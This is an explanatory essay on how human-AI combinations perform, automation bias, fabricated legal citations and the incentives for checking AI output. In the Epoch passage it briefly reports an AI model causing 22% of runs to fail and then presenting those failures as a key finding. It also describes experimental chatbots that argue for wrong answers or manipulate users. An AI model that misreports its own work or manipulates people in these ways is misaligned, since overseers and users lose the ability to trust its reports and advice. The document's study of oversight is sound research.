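Combinations of humans and AI have, on average, performed worse than whichever of the two did better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments from 2020 to 2023 and found that the combinations scored 0.23 standard deviations lower, measured by Hedges' *g*.

The average includes both gains and losses. According to figures Margondai and colleagues highlight, the combination gained 0.46 where the humans were better than the AI and lost 0.54 where the AI was better. The override condition predicts roughly this result, since people who are weaker than the model will tend to be wrong in most of their disagreements with it. Two signs suggested that the overall loss might be temporary. *Confirmation bias (2025)*, a paper on supervising AI systems, reports that the loss disappeared when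 the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. Most of the systems in the 2024 analysis were also simple classifiers that predated today's language models.

More recent research on generative AI has again found a loss from combining people with AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, drew on an almost entirely new set of 420 papers with 1,955 measured effects. People with AI did better than people without it by 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it if scores follow a bell curve. But the combination did worse than the better of human or AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations.

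AI helps people, but people with AI still tend to do worse than the best available performer working alone. Results were better where people and AI divided the work, for example by taking different sub-tasks. This fits the logic of overrides, because people and AI have less opportunity to override each other's correct answers when they do different jobs. However, this is only a correlation, and the studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

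The 0.35 estimate is tentative. It rests on only 171 of the 1,955 effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and results varied enormously between studies. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it is unlikely to cover the newest models. AI agents also did nearly all the searching, reading and extracting of numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked a sample of 30 papers at each stage, but they describe this as a sanity check and call for larger independent checks.

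### Where current models stand

Meehl's formulas predicted grades and parole violations. Current models also do work that people used to consider the expert's job, such as deciding which experiment to run next.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set human experts and AI models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data for training a language model. To test choices separately from programming skill, they had the same coding agent run everyone's experiments. Competitors only described the experiments they wanted and interpreted the results. Each had 40 hours on a single powerful chip. The 24 human experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two attempted each problem, without AI help in designing experiments.

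Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert attempt on each problem, meaning it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but entirely above 1, the value for equal efficiency. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a human expert.

The experts were still better at telling real improvements from chance, which matters a good deal for judgement. The strongest of them began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Another leading model, Claude Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. Neither the experts nor the models produced anything the graders classed as a true invention.

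The tasks in TasteVal also had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' efficiency to 0.54 times. With so few problems the drop could be chance, and the experts could see their scores. Still, most office work is more like the problems with hidden scoring.

The research group Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for employees. Every output would have needed revision or rejection if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models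 under test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November test of six models, including the two strongest, in which none met the employee standard. Epoch has already dropped making basic charts from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets them right the first time.

The difference between the two sets of results probably depends more on whether anyone can write down what counts as success than on how difficult the task is. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found the same divide within a single piece of work. Hall and Myers had models propose studies of American politics and asked graders to compare the proposals, blind, with condensed versions of papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist. Graders preferred the research designs of nearly all the 2026 models to Snyder's, but mostly found the models' questions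 less valuable than his.

That might mean that people still have better judgement about what is worth asking. But the human graders in this study did not consistently agree on which questions were good, so it is unclear what would count as better judgement. AI safety researchers agree more. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers chose the better of two research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Humans agreed with one another on an estimated 77% of the resulting pairs. Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preferences on 60%, where guessing would get 50%.

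### What a better prediction leaves out

Meehl gave the best-known reason to overrule a formula. Suppose an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the professor breaks a leg. Any sensible person would overrule the equation, because the broken leg is a rare fact that the model lacks, that anyone can verify, and that almost settles the question. Meehl worried that experts believe they have found such exceptions far too often. The hiring managers presumably thought they had found one each time they passed over a green applicant.

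Language models change this argument somewhat, because a user can type in that the leg is broken. The model can still go wrong when nobody has entered a relevant fact, such as a tremor in someone's voice or a rumour about a supplier, or when it gives too little weight to a fact it has, like the apocalypse in Collins and Thorne's puzzle. If a fact is missing, it may be sensible to add it and run the model again before overruling the result.

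A model can also be very good at predicting the wrong thing. The hiring test predicts who will stay, and a dull worker with no other options may stay longest. New York's judges were supposed to consider only whether a defendant would miss court dates, but some may have cared about violence too. A judge who jailed a dangerous defendant who was likely to appear in court would look mistaken by the algorithm's standard. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves argue that getting value from such tools requires being clear about how predictions relate to decisions and which outcomes count. Until someone has done that, accuracy figures can't show whether a model makes better decisions, and an expert who overrides a model with a bad target may be right even if the expert's decisions score worse on that target.

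Prediction can't settle every choice. The bail algorithm could reduce missed court dates by a quarter, cut the jail population by about two-fifths, or do some of each. Even a perfect forecast of every defendant's behaviour wouldn't determine which option is best, because that depends on how much a missed hearing matters compared with a month in a cell for someone who hasn't been convicted. There is a good case for a legislature or a court to make that value judgement once, in public, and for individual judges to apply it consistently. If judges each make it themselves and disagree, two defendants with identical records get different treatment depending on the courtroom, which is another source of noise.

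The claim to a hearing doesn't depend on accuracy. The divorced applicant who rings the bank about her credit score wants a loan, but she also wants someone to consider her explanation. Some laws now give people a right to human review of automated decisions, partly for this reason. Grove's results suggest that hearings can make decisions less accurate, since experts did worse relative to models when they had interviewed the person. A bank could reduce this effect by having the officer listen, correct any errors in her file, add the facts about the joint credit card and only then consult the model again. The officer would still need some power to depart from the model's result for the call to count as a hearing.

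## How people come to accept wrong answers from AI

A person who checks an AI system's answers is useful only if they reject wrong answers more often than right ones. In experiments people often do, but by a small margin, and they accept many wrong answers they could have caught. Researchers call this *automation bias*, the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than its accuracy warrants or to miss what the machine doesn't flag.

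### From suggestion to decision

In the insurance office, the software's recommendation is on the screen before the handler opens the file. The handler therefore starts from "flood damage, refuse" and looks for a reason to disagree, whereas someone without the software would start from the photographs and ask what happened to the roof. A language model also supplies a paragraph of fluent reasons, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that fluent explanations make advice seem more credible.

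Once an AI has given an answer, the person handling the case tends to stop searching. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, quotes the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, who concluded that automated cues make people less likely to "put forth the cognitive effort to seek out other diagnostic information". In 2010 Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed research from aviation, medicine and the military, and explained that such lapses occur because people have limited attention and give less of it to whatever a machine seems to be handling. This is sensible when the machine is reliable, which may be why the habit is hard to train away.

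People also become more confident when they use AI, even though all they have learned is what it told them. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) showed this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* by asking about small details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that their AI nearly always got wrong, and participants could always decline to answer. In one of the five experiments, participants without AI declined 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to AI raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%. Willingness to decline fell similarly when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested.

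An AI's answer is evidence if the AI is usually right. Marcoccia and colleagues used a fairly weak model, but the stronger ones they tried often answered correctly, so trusting a chatbot about films wasn't foolish in general. However, the participants had no idea how accurate this one was about costumes and hairstyles. They probably couldn't have found the right answer, but they could have admitted they didn't know, and almost all of them stopped doing so. In an office, the equivalent of admitting you don't know is asking the customer for more documents or passing the file to a colleague.

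### Following bad advice and missing what isn't flagged

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. The handler who refuses the storm claim because the software classified it as a flood makes an error of commission. If the software also screens for fraud but doesn't flag a claim whose photographs appeared in another customer's file last year, a handler who pays the claim without looking at the photographs makes an error of omission.

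Errors of omission are harder to prevent because the handler has nothing to check. Requiring handlers to give a reason for every recommendation they accept might catch the flood mistake, but it wouldn't help when the system fails to show an alert.

Radiologists make both kinds of error. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The most experienced group rated about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, the figures were about 80% and 20%. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of such evidence, Sánchez (2026) reports that readers' accuracy also fell sharply when the AI missed a cancer.

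Sánchez cautions that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs. The evidence of benefit in screening is stronger. In a Swedish trial with about 106,000 participants, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. If an AI makes few mistakes, radiologists can find more cancers with it than without it, even if those mistakes badly mislead them.

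### What a reviewer adds

A little algebra separates how often the AI is wrong from how often people accept its mistakes. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *r* the share of its right answers that the reviewer accepts, and *o* the share of its wrong answers that the reviewer accepts. In a yes/no task, rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one, so

*joint accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − o)*

The first term counts the right answers that survive the review, and the second counts the wrong answers that the reviewer corrects.

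Suppose the claims software is right in 900 of every 1,000 cases, so *a* = 0.90. A handler who accepts 98% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones keeps 882 right answers and corrects 20 wrong ones. Joint accuracy is 90.2%, a net gain of two correct decisions from reviewing 1,000 files. If the handler accepted only 40% of the wrong answers, joint accuracy would be 94.2%.

But a more suspicious handler isn't necessarily a better one. If *o* falls to 40% and *r* also falls, from 98% to 90%, joint accuracy drops to 87%, and the company would do better without any review. As with overrides, the reviewer has to correct more answers than they spoil, which gets harder as the software improves. A study that reports only *o* can't show whether reviewers help, because someone who rejects every answer has an *o* of zero.

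For errors of omission, *o* is the share of the system's misses that the reviewer also misses. When the system reports nothing, that counts as an answer of "nothing here".

### Consultants and doctors

In the best-known experiment on professionals, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and some training in how to use it. About half the consultants did product-development work that suited the model. Those with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

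The other half of the consultants had to recommend a strategy from a spreadsheet and some interview notes. The researchers designed this problem so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong, because the notes changed what the numbers meant. About 84% of the consultants reached the right answer without AI, compared with 70% with GPT-4 and 60% with GPT-4 and training. Today's models are far better than GPT-4, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a consultant would now receive a wrong answer. But they show that when a plausible answer is available, skilled people may stop working on a problem they could solve themselves.

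Doctors who have learned about AI's weaknesses can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while the group with unaltered recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the physicians chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician.

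The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice. It also didn't include physicians without the training, so the course may have helped somewhat.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) measured separately how physicians responded to right and wrong AI advice. They asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer questions alone, then showed them an AI system's answers with links to its sources and let them revise. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Over 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

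Physicians switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time when it was right and they had been wrong, and 35% of the time when it was wrong and they had been right, so they did not follow it blindly. When they thought at least one source supported the AI's wrong answer, they abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases. When they saw no such support, they did so in 2 of 25. These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those who were already starting to agree with the AI may have read its sources more generously.

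A low overall rate of harm can obscure how often people accept an AI's errors. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in only 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the model was wrong in only 120 of those observations, so about one in ten of its errors did this kind of harm. The overall rate was low mainly because the model was accurate, and it would rise if pathologists used a less accurate model in the same way.

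In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists first judged for themselves whether more than 25% of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI. The change was right in 29 cases and wrong in 38, so on this question the advice did more harm than good.

### Cognitive surrender

Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School describe a tendency to adopt an AI's answer as one's own with hardly any scrutiny, which they call "cognitive surrender". They argue that it is more general than automation bias, and they distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand a task to a tool but keep thinking, as when they use a calculator. Their theory adds AI, as "System 3", to the two kinds of human thinking that psychologists often call System 1 (fast and intuitive) and System 2 (slow and deliberate).

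Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used seven puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a famous puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer on some puzzles and argue for the obvious wrong answer on others.

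People working alone answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. People who could use a chatbot got 71.0% right on puzzles where it was accurate and 31.5% on puzzles where it was faulty. They opened the chat on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed correct advice 92.7% of the time and wrong advice 79.8% of the time. They were also more confident than the people working alone (77% versus 65%), and their confidence did not fall significantly as they received more faulty answers.

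With an AI that was right 90% of the time, those acceptance rates would give a joint accuracy of at most 85.5%, lower than the AI's own. This is an upper limit because the questions weren't yes/no, so someone who rejects a wrong answer can still give another wrong one. The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a better AI, although they would probably accept even more of its answers.

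But the 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. It gave the wrong answer that people are already tempted to give, and people working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. Many of those who "followed" the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the damage, though it includes people who never opened the chat.

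The word "surrender" also implies more than the experiments measured. Across the three experiments, people who consulted a faulty chatbot gave its answer 73.2% of the time, and Shaw and Nave counted every such case as surrender. That would include someone who worked through the chatbot's argument and found it convincing, while someone who hardly glanced at the chatbot and solved the puzzle alone would count as having offloaded. The experiments show overreliance, but they don't show whether people had stopped thinking, as the inversion claim requires.

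Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) accept in *Before You Think* that the theory captures something important, but they argue that it faces significant challenges as it stands and prefer a rival account called "System 0". The experimental results don't depend on which account is right.

### What workers say about their own thinking

People often cite a survey by researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University as proof that AI weakens critical thinking. In 2025 Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 knowledge workers. Workers who had more confidence in the AI's ability to do a task reported less critical thinking on it, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Many said their effort had moved from gathering information to checking it, and from writing to fitting the AI's output into their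 work.

The survey relies on people's descriptions of their own thinking, and people are bad at reporting checks they didn't make. The researchers didn't test whether anyone's work was right, so the survey doesn't give *r* or *o*. It also can't show that trust in AI causes people to think less, because on an easy task it makes sense both to trust the AI and to think less hard. The survey asked about particular tasks at one point in time, so it can't show whether anyone's ability to think critically had declined.

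People's confidence may also have more effect on whether they ask for advice than on how they use it. In the event-planning experiments in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), participants who rated their own planning ability lower asked the AI for advice more often, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they relied on the advice they received.

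### Invented citations in court

Language models sometimes invent court cases, with plausible names and reference numbers, and lawyers sometimes cite them. In the first prominent instance, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases it had given him was real, and it answered that it was. The judge fined him, a colleague and their firm $5,000. This is a clear example of overreliance, because a lawyer can check in minutes whether a case exists.

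Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about such material. On 10 October 2026 it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). That is about three times the 712 cases listed at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

Both lawyers and people representing themselves have submitted court filings with AI errors. Riana Pfefferkorn found in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that most of the American lawyers who did so worked alone or in small firms. These lawyers may have nobody to check their drafts, but they also handle a great deal of ordinary litigation, so their share of the cases doesn't prove they are more careless than other lawyers.

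The consequences for lawyers vary. In November 2025 a British immigration tribunal referred a lawyer to the profession's regulator over one invented case and four misrepresented ones. The same month, a Canadian tribunal found that a lawyer had relied on a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act" that does not exist. The outcome Charlotin records is that the tribunal declined to consider the supposed Act.

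The count doesn't give an error rate, because it includes only cases in which a court noticed the problem and wrote about it, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in the same period. beSpacific's *AI Hallucination Cases* quotes the database's warning that it does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations. To work out *o*, a researcher would need to know how many invented citations lawyers caught and deleted before filing. The rise since 2025 could reflect more use of AI, more carelessness, or judges and opposing parties who now know to check for fake citations.

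UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article which found that specialised legal search tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. These rates measure the tools' accuracy but don't show what lawyers do with the output. The database also can't reveal errors of omission. If an AI system fails to mention the precedent that would have won the case, and the lawyer doesn't look further, the filing contains nothing false for a judge to find.

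### What helps people reject wrong answers

A good remedy lowers *o* without lowering *r* much. Many remedies make people more suspicious of all the AI's answers, which can leave them worse off if the AI is usually right.

One way to reduce overreliance is to make people answer before they see the AI's advice. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which this helped. It doesn't eliminate the problem, since the dermatologists and pathologists described above answered first and still gave up some correct judgements. It may also make people cling to their first answer. The dermatologists rejected correct advice in 36% of the cases where they had been wrong, but there was no group that saw the advice first, so we can't tell how much of this was due to the order. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues tried both orders with doctors. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both improved diagnosis compared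 with conventional resources, but doctors and AI working together were not clearly better than the AI alone.

Forced pauses have a mixed record. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such interventions failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. In the paper's own experiment, 150 people planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot that sometimes tried to manipulate them, for example by flattering them or promoting a brand. Without a warning, people went along with 71.7% of the manipulated recommendations. A warning at the moment of manipulation cut this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a response to the warning, compliance was 63.0%, not significantly different from having no warning. The experiment measured compliance only with manipulated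 recommendations, so it gives a version of *o* but no *r*.

How people use the pause seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several prompts on 214 people who were reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Asking them to examine the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to their mental load. Combining several prompts did not seem to help and may have made things worse.

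Explanations tend to make people rely more on AI answers, whether those answers are right or wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large experiment that found this effect, along with less overreliance when answers included links to sources. *Is That Clear?* (2026) adds that both explanations and sources can make people less willing to ask follow-up questions. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, also covered in *AI Consilium*, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove that harm.

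A possible reason is the effort of checking. In five studies with 731 people, cited by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch. A link to a court case makes it easy to check that the case exists, but checking that it supports the argument still means reading it. Chanda's dermatologists went wrong at this second kind of check.

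Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both acceptance rates for three kinds of warning or obstacle. They gave 400 people difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The table covers only cases where the advice contradicted the first answer.

| Form of the advice | Accepted when right (*r*) | Accepted when wrong (*o*) |
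|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting uncertain words lowered *o* by 18 points and *r* by 14, though the fall in *r* could be chance. Taken at face value, these figures mean that highlighting would help in a yes/no task only if the AI were wrong in more than about 44% of its disagreements with the user. The threshold for the implied answer would be about 30%. The plain reminder did best and was the only version that significantly improved the balance between accepting right and wrong advice.

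That success may not carry over to office work. When Bo and colleagues had the same people guess the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in a jar, none of the three versions improved the balance. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer. Across the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they wrongly accepted or rejected advice than after they made the right choice.

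Telling people promptly whether they were right seems to work better. In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave did this after each puzzle and paid a small bonus for correct answers. Acceptance of the chatbot's wrong answers fell from 80% to 58%, and acceptance of its right answers rose from 88% to 92%. The design can't separate the effects of the feedback and the bonus.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied only whether participants received feedback. Participants discussed a series of reasoning questions with an AI assistant that argued for an answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and only 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without feedback, using an assistant for a while did not teach them how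 far to trust it. The assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

Many professionals work without that kind of feedback. A claims handler who wrongly refuses a storm claim finds out only if the customer complains, and customers who believe the refusal letter won't complain. The insurer could have a second person reassess from scratch a random sample of the recommendations that handlers accepted, including files the software didn't flag, and show each handler the results within the week.

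## Why workers and employers stop checking

A claims handler may stop checking the software's recommendations because checking takes time, most checks find nothing, and somebody else often bears the consequences of mistakes. For these reasons, even a diligent handler with no automation bias would sometimes be better off not checking.

### When a check pays

A check is worth making if the loss it is likely to prevent is larger than its cost:

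*e·d·s·L > c*

Checking is worthwhile for the checker when the AI's error rate is above *c/(d·s·L)*. Here *c* is the cost of the check, *d* is the chance that it catches an error, *L* is the loss from an uncaught error, and *s* is the share of that loss that falls on the checker.

Suppose an uncaught error costs $1,000, and a check takes $10 worth of the handler's time and catches half of all errors. The table shows how the threshold moves when one or two of these values change.

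| Situation | *d* | *s* | *c* | Checking pays if *e* is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The handler bears the whole loss | 0.5 | 1 | $10 | 2% |
| The handler bears a fifth of the loss | 0.5 | 0.2 | $10 | 10% |
| The handler has lost skill | 0.25 | 1 | $10 | 4% |
| A tighter target doubles the cost of time | 0.5 | 1 | $20 | 4% |
| A fifth of the loss and lost skill | 0.25 | 0.2 | $10 | 20% |

Handlers check less when the AI improves, but *e* falls too, so there are fewer errors to miss. They also stop checking when their own skills fade, even though errors are as common as before.

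Employers have a lot of control over *c*. A handler who has to close 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, and a check that runs over takes time from the next customer's file.

An employer also has an *s*, which depends on the type of error. If the software wrongly approves a claim, the insurer loses the money. If it wrongly refuses one, the customer bears most of the loss, and the insurer saves money unless the customer complains. An insurer that considers only its own costs will therefore check approvals more carefully than refusals.

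The condition also leaves out the risk that a check will change a right answer to a wrong one. At an error rate of 2%, a check in the first row prevents an average of $10 in losses, but if checking made one right answer in a hundred wrong, it would add an average of $9.80 in losses.

### When stopping is efficient

If the AI is wrong in 1% of files, a check in the first row costs $10 and saves $5 on average. As long as *L* includes everyone's losses, the handler should stop checking and do something more useful. Choosing to stop is a judgement about how to spend time, and it doesn't make the handler act like a machine.

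At an error rate of 5%, the check saves $25 on average and costs $10, so it is worth making. But a handler who bears a fifth of the loss gains only $5 from the check and has no financial reason to make it.

Rare, large losses make this worse. Suppose one error in a thousand costs $1 million instead of $1,000. The average loss per error roughly doubles, so the threshold should fall from 2% to about 1%. But a handler who has seen a few dozen errors has probably never seen a large one, and will act as if large ones don't happen. Most employees also can't pay for a million-dollar mistake. If losing the job would cost the handler $50,000, *s* for that error is at most 5%.

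Each user also has too little incentive to check for errors that many users share. Suppose a hundred insurers use the same model, which misreads one kind of storm damage in 0.1% of files. A check for this error saves the insurer that does it 50 cents on average. If catching the error once led the supplier to correct the model for everyone, the same check could be worth $50 across all the insurers, but each would still prefer that another did the checking.

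### How lost skill feeds back

A handler who stops checking gets less practice, which lowers *d* and makes checking even less worthwhile. A sensible decision to stop can therefore become hard to reverse.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 3% of files, and a handler who bears the whole loss checks them because checking is worthwhile when the error rate is above 2%. A new version cuts the error rate to 1.5%, so the handler stops. After two years without practice, the handler can catch only a quarter of errors instead of half, which raises the threshold for checking to 4%. Then the insurer rewrites its policies and the error rate returns to 3%, but the handler does not start checking again.

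Neither decision was foolish by itself, but the handler counted only what each check would find and ignored its value as practice. A worker paid by the file has little reason to count that value, although the employer might. The example assumes a rate at which skill fades, and the actual rate would have to be measured.

Small differences in skill can also produce large differences in behaviour. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI, or give it to the AI and verify the result. Each additional unit of work delegated changes the worker's payoff by the same amount, so the best choice is nearly always to delegate everything or nothing. Of two colleagues who are almost equally good at spotting errors, one may therefore check the AI's output carefully while the other signs it unchecked.

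In this model, AI can make the institution worse off, because the institution loses more from a failure than the worker does and can't directly control how much the worker checks. The worker can't end up worse off, because they can ignore the AI. Huang and colleagues get this result with perfectly rational workers. Their model covers a single task with fixed abilities, so it doesn't include the loss of skill over time.

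### Time limits and bonuses

The amount of AI output that needs review has grown quickly in some places. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) cites Google's statement that AI generates about three-quarters of its new code, which engineers then approve. The share was about half in late 2025. These shares don't measure how long an engineer spends on each approval, which is what matters for *c*.

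An experiment with a time limit gives some idea of how people trade speed against care. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) gave 180 people five minutes to classify 30 distorted images, or ten seconds per image. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted the answer or classified the image themselves. Classifying an image themselves left them less time for the others.

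Accepting the AI's answer can be rational even for someone who would do better alone. If a person would be right 80% of the time and the AI 75%, working alone is worth the extra effort only if the person values avoiding that effort at less than 5% of the sum of the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

One group earned 6 pence for each correct answer, however they reached it. Two other groups earned 3 pence, plus a bonus for correct answers they worked out themselves. The bonus was either 3 pence on every image or 6 pence only on images where the AI was unsure.

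| Payment | Accepted the AI's answer outright | Accuracy | Images completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus where the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonus on every image mostly changed which button people pressed. Many chose to work alone and then entered the AI's answer, and some admitted they did this for the money. The targeted bonus did better, raising accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on images that people tend to classify better than the AI. But people also got through fewer images, so an employer who wanted this care would have to accept slower work.

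Holstein and colleagues gave everyone the same five-minute limit, so their experiment can't show what happens when a manager shortens it. An insurer could find out by randomly assigning claims handlers different daily targets, adding some files with known errors, and counting how many of those errors each group catches.

### Paying people to find rare errors

Paying for accuracy gets more expensive as the AI improves. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the "human-AI contracting paradox".

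Suppose an insurer pays a bonus for every correct file. A check raises the chance that a file is correct by *e·d*, so the handler will check only if the bonus is larger than *c/(e·d)*. With *c* at $10 and *d* at 0.5, the bonus must be more than $1,000 per file when the AI is wrong 2% of the time, and more than $10,000 when it is wrong 0.2% of the time. Nearly every file is correct even without a check, so the insurer would pay this bonus on nearly every file.

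More complicated bonus schemes don't solve the problem. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that if pay depends only on accuracy and can't be negative, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. The result also holds for random spot checks, because someone who copies a very accurate AI will pass nearly all of them.

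Their remedy is to plant errors and pay people for catching them. If the insurer plants an error in 5% of files and pays $400 for each one found, a check earns the handler $10 on average (0.05 × 0.5 × $400), however good the AI is. The insurer also pays about $10 per file, which just covers the handler's time. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags.

This makes checking affordable, but not necessarily worthwhile. If the AI is wrong in 0.2% of files and each error costs $1,000, the check saves only $1. Planted errors make sense where a missed error would be very expensive. They have to look like the AI's real mistakes, or handlers will learn to spot the fakes and check nothing else. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing the AI's past mistakes.

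Employers may prefer to avoid the expense of checking. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, reports Bastani and Cachon's finding that a rational employer might limit its use of AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The idea that worse AI might produce better decisions comes partly from an experiment with professional recruiters. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to each review 44 job applications and pick out candidates with strong maths skills. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so there was a right answer for every candidate. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate, plus up to $20 for accuracy.

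He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time, or almost always. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The recruiters reviewed four applications alone and eight for practice with feedback, and the remaining 32 counted. The table leaves out the nearly perfect AI, and the figures it gives for recruiters with AI combine the no-AI averages with the differences Dell'Acqua estimated.

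| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's advice | – | 53% | 74% |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent much longer on each application than those with the better AI, who spent about as long as recruiters with no AI. So the better AI didn't clearly make people less careful than they would have been alone. But the two AI groups didn't differ significantly in how often they clicked to see more of an application, which is another measure of effort.

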